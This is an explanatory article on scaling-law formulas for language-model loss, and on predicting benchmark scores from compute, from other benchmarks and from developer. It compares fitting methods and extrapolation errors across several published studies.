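A researcher can work out how the loss must behave in extreme cases and write a formula that behaves that way, instead of having a program search for one. The published tests compare such formulas with the Chinchilla form, which is two power laws plus a constant. On grids of training runs, the richer formulas usually predict the largest runs better, often with less than half the error. But most of these tests come from the people who invented the formulas, and the results for one of the richest formulas depend heavily on who fits it.

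### Building a formula from its limits

Bryant and Liu built their formula this way. Its inputs are N, the number of parameters; D, the number of unique training tokens; and T, the total number of tokens the model reads, counting repeats. A model that reads its data ten times has T = 10D. The Chinchilla form uses a single symbol for D and T. Bryant and Liu then list what the loss should approach as each input becomes very small or very large.

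| Limit | Loss should approach | Chinchilla form gives |
|---|---|---|
| N → 0 | L₀ | infinity |
| D → 0 | L₀ | infinity |
| T → 0 | L₀ | infinity |
| N → ∞, with D and T finite | L₀ | E + B/D^β |
| N and T → ∞, with D finite | L₀ | no answer, because T = D |
| N, D and T → ∞ | E | E |

L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing, is ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or 10.37 for 32,000 tokens. The Chinchilla form has the right limit only in the last row.

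The loss has to stay between E and L₀, so Bryant and Liu write it as E plus a fraction of the distance between them:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

Here h measures how short of resources a run is. At h = 0 the loss is E, at h = 1 it is halfway to L₀, and as h grows it approaches L₀. Other curves have the same limits, and one of them, 1 − e^(−h), did about as well in their tests. They chose h/(1 + h) because it is easy to invert, so a developer can work out the h required for a target loss.

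The shortage h is a sum, so a single very large term is enough to push the loss to its ceiling:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The term a/N^α accounts for the model being too small. The term b/T^β accounts for too little training, and it shrinks with every token the model reads, new or repeated. The term c·N^γ/D^δ accounts for the model's overfitting, which increases with model size and decreases with the amount of unique data. The formula has eight free parameters (E, a, b, c, α, β, γ and δ), because L₀ is known in advance. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is nearly equal to h. If overfitting is also negligible and T = D, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla form with A = (L₀ − E)·a and B = (L₀ − E)·b.

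The fourth and fifth rows of the table are the most debatable. They imply that an enormous model with a fixed dataset ends up no better than one that has learned nothing. Experiments on "double descent" have found that test error can rise as models grow and then fall again. Bryant and Liu acknowledge that their formula can't produce this pattern, and they did not see it in their own runs. But their fits give the two rows only weak support. For the small networks they trained, the fitted γ was 0.109 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.107 on photographs (CIFAR-100), 0.032 on children's stories (TinyStories) and zero on a fluid-flow problem (Darcy). With γ = 0.109, a model 1,000 times larger has an overfitting term only 2.1 times larger, and with γ = 0, model size has no effect on the term. The grid of language models that read the same data many times gave a much larger γ of 0.793. The published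 grid of 35 runs gave 2.678, but the fitted overfitting term there is close to zero, so its exponent means little.

### Where the two formulas agree and where they part

For the 245 Chinchilla runs, Bryant and Liu's fit is

h = 0.050·n^(−0.402) + 0.002·t^(−1.295) + 0.091·n^0.013·d^(−0.182)

L = 1.459 + 8.914·h/(1 + h)

where n is the model size divided by 871 million parameters, and t and d are the total and unique tokens divided by 15.8 billion. Those divisors are the typical values in the grid. At that point n, t and d are all 1, so h = 0.143 and the loss is 1.459 + 8.914 × 0.143/1.143 = 2.57. The Chinchilla form with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants gives 1.817 + 0.375 + 0.388 = 2.58.

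| Run | Chinchilla form | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 871 million parameters, 15.8 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| 871 million parameters, 1 million tokens | 15.5 | 10.36 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.97 | 1.89 |

In the second row, the Chinchilla form predicts a loss far above 10.37, the loss of a model that guesses at random, while the richer formula stays just below that ceiling. The third row matters more because nobody plans a training run like the one in the second. It describes the Chinchilla model itself, which is larger than any run in the grid. The two predictions there are only 4% apart, but further scaling could lower the loss by only 0.16 more under the corrected Chinchilla form, compared with 0.43 under Bryant and Liu's fit, where E is 1.46. The 95% interval for their E runs from 0.42 to 1.88, so the same 245 runs are compatible with either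 answer.

The formulas also disagree when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. On the grid of repeated-data runs, Bryant and Liu's constants predict a loss of about 3.1 for a model with 450 million parameters trained for 22 passes on 795 million unique tokens, and about 4.3 for a model 16 times larger with the same data and number of passes. The predicted best size for that dataset is around 590 million parameters, and it would be about five times larger with ten times as much unique data. The Chinchilla form always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, whatever its constants.

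### Four rivals

Bryant and Liu compared their formula with the Chinchilla form and four others.

| Form | Formula for the loss | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| M4 | E + (L₀ − E)/(1 + (x/x₀)^c) | 3 |
| Broken neural scaling law | a + b·x^(−c₀), times (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ) for each break i | 3, plus 3 per break |
| Muennighoff | E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β | 7 |
| Farseer | exp(a₃·N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂·N^β + b₂)·D^(−exp(a₁·N^α + b₁)) | 9 |

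Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, Behnam Neyshabur and Xiaohua Zhai proposed M4 in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022). It takes a single input x (model size, data or compute) and keeps the loss between E and L₀. Bryant and Liu's formula becomes M4 when h has only one term, (x₀/x)^c. They describe the original M4 as implicit, meaning L appears on both sides of the equation, but the version they fitted is explicit and has three constants. The original may therefore be more flexible than their results suggest.

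*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero and colleagues, 2023) defines a broken neural scaling law as a power law whose slope on logarithmic axes changes at one or more points. The slope is −c₀ well below the break at d₁ and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it, and f₁ sets how sharp the bend is. If c₁ is negative enough, the curve turns upwards, so this form can describe a loss that falls and then rises. The data alone determine where the breaks go, so a fit can't predict a later break if its data show no sign of one.

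Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the Chinchilla form but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number, D′, in which each repeat counts for less than the one before:

D′ = D·(1 + R·(1 − e^(−(T/D − 1)/R)))

If R is 15, reading a dataset 16 times is worth about 10.5 times as much as reading it once, and no number of repeats makes it worth more than 16 times as much. A similar formula limits the effective size of a model that is too large for its data. Under these formulas, extra repeats and parameters eventually stop helping but never do harm.

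Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced Farseer in *Predictable Scale*, after training about 1,000 models using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They measured loss in bits per character rather than per token. For each of the 21 model sizes in their main grid, they subtracted the loss after √2·D tokens from the loss after D tokens, which cancels everything that depends only on model size. The differences fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so for each size the loss followed a power law in the amount of training data plus a constant. The exponent and coefficient of the power law changed with model size.

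They then did a small symbolic regression by hand, trying a few transformations (leaving a quantity alone, taking its logarithm, raising it to a power) to describe those changes and keeping the combination with the smallest error. The best option was clear for the constant, with an error of 0.0011 compared with 0.0083 for the next option, but not for the exponent and coefficient, where the errors were 0.1125 and 0.1148.

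With Farseer's published constants, the exponent on data falls from about 0.42 for the smallest model to 0.21 for the largest, so doubling the data cuts the data term by 25% for the smallest model but only 13% for the largest. The formula also has no irreducible loss. With unlimited data, it predicts a loss of 0.45 bits per character for a billion-parameter model and about 0.10 for a trillion-parameter model, and this limit approaches zero as models grow. No natural text is perfectly predictable, so the formula must fail at some scale, though perhaps not one that anybody will reach.

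### Fitting by log residuals

Bryant and Liu fitted every formula in the same way. For each run they took the log residual, r = ln(predicted loss) − ln(actual loss), which is roughly the percentage error, so a 2% miss counts the same whether the loss is 8 or 2. They minimised the Huber loss of these residuals, which is ½r² when |r| ≤ 0.05 and 0.05·(|r| − 0.025) when it is larger. A residual of 0.5 adds 0.024 to the total, compared with 0.125 under ½r², so a few odd runs have less influence on the fitted curve.

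They also divided each input by its typical value, as in the worked example above. Without this step, a coefficient and its exponent are hard to estimate separately. Hoffmann and colleagues' original B is a fifth of the corrected one, but because their exponent also differs, the two data terms are only about 30% apart at 15.8 billion tokens. An optimiser can therefore change the coefficient and exponent a lot together without changing the fit much. After the division, each coefficient is the size of its term in the middle of the data.

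An optimiser can still settle on a poor fit if it starts from a bad point, so for their main fits they ran it from 30 random starting points per formula and kept the best result. They used 200 for Farseer because it has more local optima.

They then ran the extrapolation tests described earlier, which hold out the runs with the most compute or the most unique data, on nine grids (their own four and the five published ones). They report median errors over 200 bootstrap refits. Each refit used 8 starts, or 50 for Farseer.

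### What the comparison found

Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests, beating the best other formula by a median factor of 1.5. The table gives the errors, as approximate percentages of the loss, on the two largest grids of language models trained on a single pass through their data.

| Form | Chinchilla runs, most compute | Chinchilla runs, most data | Farseer runs, most compute | Farseer runs, most data |
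|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Muennighoff | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| M4 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Broken law, two breaks | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Farseer | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bryant and Liu | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

For a loss of 2, an error of 2.3% is 0.046 and one of 0.8% is 0.016. The difference of 0.03 matters because all further scaling might reduce the loss by only 0.16. The broken law has nine constants and M4 has three, but their errors are the same to the precision shown. M4 uses only the amount of data here, and the broken law takes a single quantity that combines the inputs, so neither can separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence of how they would do with one input, the setting they were designed for.

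Only 17 of the 18 tests are distinct. On the grid of 35 runs, every form has exactly the same error and interval in the compute and data tests, so the runs with the most compute must also be the ones with the most data.

Bryant and Liu's formula predicted less accurately than an alternative in two tests, both on small grids of models they had trained themselves. On the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, its error was about 18%, compared with 8% for Muennighoff's form and 17% for the Chinchilla form. On the MNIST runs with the most data, its error was 14%, compared with 12% for the Chinchilla form. Removing the ceiling from their formula reduced these errors to 12% and 10%, even though the lack of a ceiling was one of the three faults in the Chinchilla form that they had set out to correct.

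The same tests show which part of the formula accounts for its accuracy on language models. These are the errors on the most expensive runs, again as percentages.

| Grid | Full formula | Without the ceiling | Without the overfitting term | Chinchilla form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (245 runs) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Farseer (400) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Repeated data (232) | 6.0 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
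| Long training (35) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Kaplan-style training (238) | 6.3 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 9.8 |

On the Chinchilla and Farseer grids, nearly all of the gain comes from the overfitting term. But every model in those grids was trained for a single pass over its data, so there is little overfitting to describe. On the Chinchilla runs γ is 0.013, so the term hardly depends on model size and is in effect a second power law in the amount of data. It supplies 64% of h at the middle of the grid. Bryant and Liu point this out, and say that such a grid cannot separate this term from the undertraining term. The formula therefore predicts those runs well, but its overfitting term does not measure overfitting there.

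Extra flexibility can also make predictions less accurate. When Bryant and Liu held out a random fifth of the Chinchilla runs at a time to test interpolation, their formula's average error was 2.8%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla form. Its errors on the five parts ranged from 0.5% to 9%, with most near the low end.

### Farseer's own extrapolation test

Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to models with 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters and predicted six runs outside the grid, the largest with 25.1 billion parameters. Farseer's error was 0.47% on that model and averaged 0.50% over all six runs, compared with an average of 2.68% for the Chinchilla form. Farseer therefore cut the error by about 81%. Their abstract reports a 433% reduction, which is impossible because an error can't fall by more than 100%.

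They also describe the 25.1-billion-parameter model as more than an order of magnitude beyond the largest one they fitted, but it has only about four times as many parameters. Bryant and Liu, who used the same data, estimate that the seven large runs Li and colleagues held back used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run. A developer who trains small models to plan a frontier run has to extrapolate much further than that.

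The 25.1-billion-parameter run was not fully held out either, because Li and colleagues used it to settle part of their method. They had to decide whether N should include the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Both definitions fitted the smaller models well. At 25.1 billion parameters, the error was 0.029 with the embeddings counted and less than a quarter of that without them, so they sensibly left them out. If 0.029 is a relative error like the others, counting embeddings makes Farseer about as inaccurate as the Chinchilla form, so the definition of N matters as much here as the choice of formula.

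They also fitted Farseer to grids that included progressively larger models, and used each fit to predict models with 6.4 billion parameters. The error was 0.60% when the grid went up to 1.9 billion parameters and 0.06% when it went up to 5.4 billion. Most of Farseer's accuracy near its grid therefore comes from fitting it to models almost as large as the one it predicts.

### What other teams found

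Two studies found similar errors for the Chinchilla form on these large runs. Li and colleagues measured an average error of 2.68% on their six runs. Videau and colleagues, who fitted all the formulas with a single optimiser, measured 2.46% on the seven runs that Li and colleagues released.

Farseer's accuracy is less clear. On the same seven runs, Videau and colleagues found an average error of 2.43%, with a standard deviation of 1.93 between refits, which is no better than the Chinchilla form and about five times what Li and colleagues reported. Across their two full grids, Farseer did worse than the Chinchilla form in six of eight comparisons, including interpolation on the grid Li and colleagues designed it for. Part of the difference arises because Videau and colleagues left the three largest model sizes and the longest runs out of the fit. But that can't explain the poor interpolation,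 because Farseer, with nine constants, should match runs inside its own grid better than a formula with five.

The likely cause is the fitting method. Li and colleagues warn that ordinary regression does badly on Farseer. Even after more than 30,000 attempts from different starting points, its errors were about ten times as large as those of their own method, which fits the exponent, the coefficient and the constant in stages. Yet Bryant and Liu used ordinary regression, with 50 starts for each bootstrap refit, and got a typical error of 0.4% on the same grid, less than half that of the Chinchilla form. They had centred the inputs first, which may have made the difference. Farseer is risky to use if some competent teams can fit it and others can't, because a user with no other team's results to compare against might not notice a bad fit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) gives Farseer some outside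 support, reporting errors of 0.82% for Farseer and 1.03% for the Chinchilla form on 117 code models, although these are errors on the runs used for fitting.

Videau and colleagues also proposed a rival with one more constant than the Chinchilla form, which they call Skaling:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla form. The exponent k restores an interaction between model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula had and the Chinchilla form dropped. If a formula adds a term in N to a term in D, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau and colleagues estimated the interaction directly from the Farseer grid and found that, in most cases, extra data helped larger models more. Skaling reproduces this if k is below 1. Bryant and Liu's ceiling has the same effect, because h/(1 + h) flattens as h grows, so a gain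 in one resource helps less while another is scarce.

| Average error (%) | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer grid, more data | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer grid, far outside | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Videau and colleagues' grid, far outside | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Skaling predicts clearly better than the power law just outside the grid. Far outside, it is barely ahead on Li and colleagues' runs, and its large lead on Videau and colleagues' own runs is based on three models.

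The richer formulas had their largest advantage when Videau and colleagues fitted them only to low-compute runs, meaning small models trained on varying amounts of data and models of varying size trained on little data. On the Farseer grid, this cut the compute for fitting by a factor of ten. The Chinchilla form's error on the far runs rose from 2.46% to 9.82%, while Skaling's fell to 1.51%. The low-compute runs lie along the edges of the grid, where the missing interaction distorts the Chinchilla form most.

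No outside group has tested Bryant and Liu's formula in a comparable way. Videau and colleagues published three months later but compared Skaling only with the Chinchilla form and Farseer. Both papers use the seven large Farseer runs, so a direct comparison would need no new training runs.

A quadratic in the logarithms of the inputs also predicts well at short range. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones. The quadratic missed by 0.79% on average, compared with 1.34% for a trimmed power law. It is also easier to fit, because its constants enter linearly and it needs no optimiser with random starts. But a quadratic that flattens as the loss falls must eventually turn back up, so it is unsafe for distant forecasts.

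### When the simpler formula is enough

Once a developer has chosen the number of tokens per parameter, the formula needs only one input, the total compute C. If D is a fixed multiple of N, then C is proportional to N², and the two terms of the Chinchilla form become power laws in C with exponents α/2 and β/2. With the corrected constants these are 0.174 and 0.183, which are too close to tell apart, so the formula reduces to L = A·C^(−0.18) + E. Skaling reduces to the same form when α and β are equal. Videau and colleagues fitted a separate power law like this for each ratio of tokens to parameters, as DeepSeek has done, and treated its accuracy as the best a formula could achieve at that ratio. Each fit has three constants, but it doesn't show whether the chosen ratio was a good one.

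*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also supports the one-input approach. On the 245 Chinchilla runs, the two-input Chinchilla form fitted worse than a neural network or kernel regression, neither of which produces a readable formula. Power laws in the data alone, with a separate curve for each model size, fitted very well, with a typical error of about 0.009 in the loss. However, separate curves use far more constants in total and can't predict a size that isn't in the data. The neural network and the Chinchilla form still implied fairly similar ways to divide compute between size and data. A formula that fits poorly can therefore still give the right split within the range of its data, but the formulas diverge outside that range. Videau and colleagues calculate that, at frontier scale, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs a hundredfold between the Chinchilla form and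 Skaling.

The number of runs and their noise matter too. Suppose that Skaling is the true law and that the best Chinchilla fit is typically 0.7% away from it, which is about the gap on the Farseer grid. Skaling's exponent k adds two nodes and a constant to the formula. Under the condition derived by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, 302 runs are enough to detect the exponent if the noise in the loss is below about 3%, but 20 runs are enough only if the noise is below about 0.8%. In the repeated-data grid, Bryant and Liu found that runs with identical settings typically differed by 0.027, or nearly 1% of a loss of 3, and in three cases by 0.17 or more. With only 20 runs that noisy, it is probably not worth fitting more than five constants.

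Even the Chinchilla form's five constants can be too many to fit reliably. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fitted the form separately to models trained with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fits were numerically unstable and their constants were strongly correlated. Sharing most of the constants across optimisers, with a rescaling factor for each optimiser, sharply reduced extrapolation error.

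All of these results concern loss. Bryant and Liu say that performance on downstream tasks is outside the scope of their formula, and Li and colleagues avoided benchmarks partly because test questions can leak into training data. If a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is several times as large as the differences between these formulas' errors in predicting loss.

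## How well can benchmark scores be predicted from a few dozen public models?

When one team trains every model in the same way, a good formula can predict the loss of a somewhat larger model to within 1% or 2%. Benchmark scores, which mostly come from models released by many different developers, are harder to predict. If a new model has scores on some common benchmarks, a short formula can often predict its score on another. With only the model's training compute, release date and developer, a forecast will typically miss by about 12 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

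### Why public models do not share one curve

Researchers usually estimate training compute as 6·N·D, or six operations per parameter per training token. The table lists six of the 77 base models in Ruan and colleagues' data. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.17 | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 43.8% | 12.8% |
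| Code Llama 7B | 106 | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen-14B | 252 | 67.7% | 35.4% |
| Llama 30B | 273 | 58.5% | 20.7% |
| BLOOM | 387 | 30.9% | 12.2% |

Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute, and it beats BLOOM by 13 points, although BLOOM used 330 times as much compute as Phi-1.5. Part of the gap arises because Microsoft trained the Phi models largely on synthetic text, and the 6·N·D estimate leaves out the compute used to generate that text with other models. The rest comes from differences in data and training methods, which the estimate also does not account for.

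Code Llama 7B's scores are harder to predict. Meta made the model by training Llama 2 7B further on code, which raised total training compute by about 26%. The extra training raised the programming score by 21 points and lowered the MMLU score by 13. A formula in which every score rises with compute can't describe both changes.

The simplest remedy is to fit each family separately, with its own slope and intercept:

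logit(error) = β_f·log C + α_f

Here C is the training compute, f is the family, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) converts a score between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number. For 77 models in 21 families, this formula needs 42 constants for each benchmark. The fits will look better than they are, because there are fewer than four models per family on average. If a family has three models at evenly spaced values of log C, and their scores rise with size, the share of variation that a straight line explains (R²) is at least 0.75. It is above 0.9 whenever the middle score lies between about 21% and 79% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

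### Predicting one benchmark from others

Ruan and colleagues' solution was to stop using compute as the input. Instead, they applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). This method finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects coding.

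These three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, serve as a model's capability score. For a new target benchmark, the formula is

accuracy = h/(1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

where h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1, which came out at 1 in most experiments. There are only five constants to fit to the target scores. The 24 weights inside the components come from the eight common benchmarks, so estimating them uses up none of the target data.

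To relate capability to compute, a researcher again groups models by family. Within each family, every component is a linear function of log C, with a slope and intercept specific to that family. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the same formula converts capability into the target score for all of them. Ruan and colleagues also use these fits to express each model's capability in a common unit, the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

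This scaling law is "observational" because fitting it doesn't require training any models. It is of little use for forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet, because predicting a score on a new benchmark requires the model's scores on the old ones. Forecasting an untrained model means going back to the family's line in log C, which is fitted to three to five points. Ruan and colleagues clarified in a later version of the paper that their predictions rest on benchmark scores, not training compute.

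### How the predictions held up

The main test used the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B to fit the formula, and the other 30 to check its predictions. The targets included four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump at a certain scale: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The capability score predicted the held-out models much more accurately than compute or model size did. With so many models, the apparent jumps also turned out to be smooth S-shaped curves. In a study with only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep curve looks like a jump.

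Many of the 47 models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues made the prediction test harder. They cut the compute limit by three quarters and removed GSM8K from the common benchmarks, because scores on school mathematics make arithmetic scores very easy to predict.

Holding out the models above a compute limit does not guarantee that they are more capable than the models used for fitting, though. BLOOM is above the limit and scores 31% on MMLU, while Phi-2 is below it and scores 58%. The formula predicts from capability, so its prediction for BLOOM is an interpolation. Only the strongest held-out models, such as Llama 3 70B (79%), test extrapolation.

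The preregistered test is better evidence because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that had not been released. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then checked them against 20 newer models released by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the emergent tasks. But the test still began by measuring each new model on the common benchmarks, so it shows that the relationship between benchmarks was stable over four months, not that anyone could have forecast how good the new models would be.

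There is less evidence on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues used two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top tenth of models on each. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The formula predicted all three scores accurately from models that did much worse, but three predictions are too few to show how large the errors usually are. The fitted weights make sense, with HumanEval among the most important predictors on both benchmarks.

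They also used the method to predict how much a technique will help larger models. On GSM8K, they fitted one curve to scores with plain prompts and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason step by step. The gap between the curves is the predicted benefit, which grows with capability. The benefit of sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer grows much less.

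A researcher with a small budget may not need all the models. Ruan and colleagues looked for the subset that minimises the total variance of the formula's predictions for all the models. Like leverage, this variance does not depend on the target scores. They tried every combination of the 21 families within a given budget. With 12 models chosen this way, the curves for the GSM8K experiment were close to those from all 47. The calculation assumes the formula is right, so it favours models that help estimate the constants precisely over models that might show the formula to be wrong.

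Ruan and colleagues identify contamination as a weakness that no choice of models can fix. If a model's training data include MMLU questions, its capability score goes up but its performance on a new benchmark doesn't, so the prediction will be too high.

### Shared slopes and prediction intervals

Cai and colleagues kept compute in the formula and made the families share most of the constants. They give each model four hidden skills, and each skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

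skill = family ability + β₀·log s + β₁·log t + β₂·log s·log t

The three slopes are the same for every family, so families differ only in their starting level. The family abilities come from a common bell-shaped distribution. This pulls the estimate for a family with one or two models towards the average, which is sensible with so little data. Each benchmark has its own weights on the four skills, and the S-shaped curve described earlier turns the weighted sum into a score.

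To give the skills a meaning, Cai and colleagues tied each one to an "anchor" benchmark that depends on that skill alone. The anchors are MATH (mathematics), IFEval (following instructions), HellaSwag (common sense) and BBH (logic and language puzzles). The system has 78 constants for about 2,300 scores. Giving each of the 170 families its own slope and intercept for each of the four skills would have required at least 1,360.

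| Slope (standard error) | MATH | IFEval | HellaSwag | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, β₀ | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.656 (0.107) |
| Training tokens, β₁ | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.384 (0.076) | 0.445 (0.154) |
| Interaction, β₂ | 0.026 (0.024) | 0.154 (0.034) | −0.039 (0.015) | 0.010 (0.050) |

Mathematical skill rises mostly with the amount of training data, and common sense mostly with model size. Cai and colleagues use these slopes to work out the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute on each skill. Since compute is proportional to s·t, log s and log t have a fixed sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

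log t − log s = (β₁ − β₀)/β₂

For instruction following, the right-hand side is 0.134/0.154, or 0.87. With s in billions and t in trillions, that means about 2,400 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. For mathematics, the right-hand side is 0.342/0.026, or about 13, which would mean roughly half a billion tokens per parameter.

Cai and colleagues avoid such absurd answers by keeping s and t within the range of their data, so the optimum usually ends up at the edge of that range. For a budget of 1.6×10²² operations, the recommended model has 180 million parameters and 15 trillion training tokens for mathematics, and 17.8 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens for common sense. This evidence is too weak to justify training either model. The Chinchilla form has a sensible optimum because each of its terms flattens out as its input grows. Here, skill is nearly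 linear in the logarithm of each input, so the optimum puts almost everything into whichever input has the steeper slope.

The slope for training tokens may also be too high. Developers often train every size in a family on the same number of tokens, such as 2 trillion for all the Llama 2 models and 15 trillion for both Llama 3 models. Most of the information about tokens therefore comes from comparisons between families, and families with more tokens tend to be newer, with better data and methods. The family ability is meant to account for those improvements, but the formula treats it as unrelated to the number of tokens, so the fit may attribute some of the improvement to tokens.

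The most useful addition is a prediction interval. Cai and colleagues draw a set of constants from the constants' estimated distribution, then a family ability that fits the family's known scores, then a score from the benchmark's noise distribution. They repeat this many times and take the range that contains 95% of the results. To test these intervals, they withheld about ten models, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B, but kept smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score.

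That is a good result for models when smaller models from the same family are in the data, but it doesn't show how well the intervals would work for a new family. Ten models and twelve benchmarks give at most 120 intervals, and about six of those should miss the actual score if the 95% coverage is accurate. So "nearly all" could mean that the intervals are the right width or that they are too wide.

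The width of the prediction intervals comes mainly from noise in the scores, not from uncertainty in the constants. Under the formula, a score with mean μ has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is fitted for each benchmark. If φ were 99, a predicted score of 50% would have a standard deviation of 5 points and an interval of about ±10, even if every constant were known exactly, so adding more models would hardly narrow it. The widest intervals are for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Neither score rises cleanly with model size.

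Cai and colleagues treat a fine-tuned model and its base as two separate families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Their theory assumes families are independent, but Llama 3 Instruct starts from Llama 3's parameters. The effective sample size is therefore probably smaller than 170, and the standard errors in the table are probably too small. Yi-1.5 and its chat version support this, since they differ clearly in instruction following but very little in the other three skills.

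### Compute, date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the variation in scores comes from compute and how much from the developer's skill. They collected 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models because the data do not include the compute those models use while answering. Most have published parameters, but 16 are proprietary models whose compute is an outside estimate. The score is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. Their formula is

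logit(score) = −21.10 + 0.789·log₁₀C + period + developer + residual

There are three release periods, and each of ten major developers has its own constant, as does each group of smaller ones. For a Meta model from the last period with 10²⁴ operations of compute, the formula gives −21.10 + 18.94 + 0.69 + 0.54 = −0.93, which is a predicted score of 28%. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 and raises the prediction to 46%.

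Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide R² among the predictors. It adds the predictors to the formula in every possible order and averages how much each one improves R². In an invented example, compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developer alone explains 25%, and both together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it goes first and 25 if it goes second, so its share is the average, 32.5 points. Developer adds 25 points if it goes first and 10 if it goes second, so its share is 17.5 points.

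In the real data, compute explains 32% of the variation, developer 14–18%, and release period only a few per cent. The largest share, 47%, is unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%. These shares depend on the sample as well as the technology, since compute will explain more in any dataset that contains a wider range of compute.

The 47% also determines how accurately the formula predicts scores. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of the residuals uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after the formula allows for developer and date. That gap is 1.27 logits (0.789·log₁₀41). If the residuals follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.5 logits, and a model with a predicted score of 50% will typically score between 38% and 62%.

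Mertens and colleagues convert every constant into a compute multiplier, 10^(constant/0.789), where 0.789 is the slope. The last period's constant of 0.692 becomes 7.5, so a model from 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute as one from late 2024 to get the same score. Microsoft's multiplier relative to small developers is about 60. These multipliers are very sensitive to the slope, which has a standard error of 0.192. Microsoft's would be about 230 if the slope were one standard error lower, and about 27 if it were one standard error higher. Microsoft also developed Phi, so some of its apparent efficiency probably comes from not counting the compute used to generate Phi's synthetic training text.

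The developer constants also change with model size. In separate fits to the smaller and larger halves of the major developers' models, Meta is 2.2 logits worse than Nvidia at equal compute among the smaller models and 2.0 logits better among the larger ones. Because the advantage reverses with size, it doesn't reflect a general skill at training models.

The slope on compute also changes, from 1.096 in the smaller half to 0.467 in the larger half. This matters for the paper's main conclusion that compute drives progress at the frontier. The frontier comparison is between Llama 2 70B, which scores 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, which scores 84.6%.

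| Source of the change | Change in logits |
|---|---|
| Compute (about 5,000 times more) | +2.9 |
| Release period | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

With the single slope of 0.789, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. With the slope for larger models, it would account for about 1.7 logits, or roughly 70% of the improvement. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer explain all of the improvement on its own. The smaller slope may be too low, because errors in the estimated compute of proprietary models tend to flatten a fitted line. Mertens and colleagues report that their results hold when they fit more flexible curves or remove the 16 models with outside estimates.

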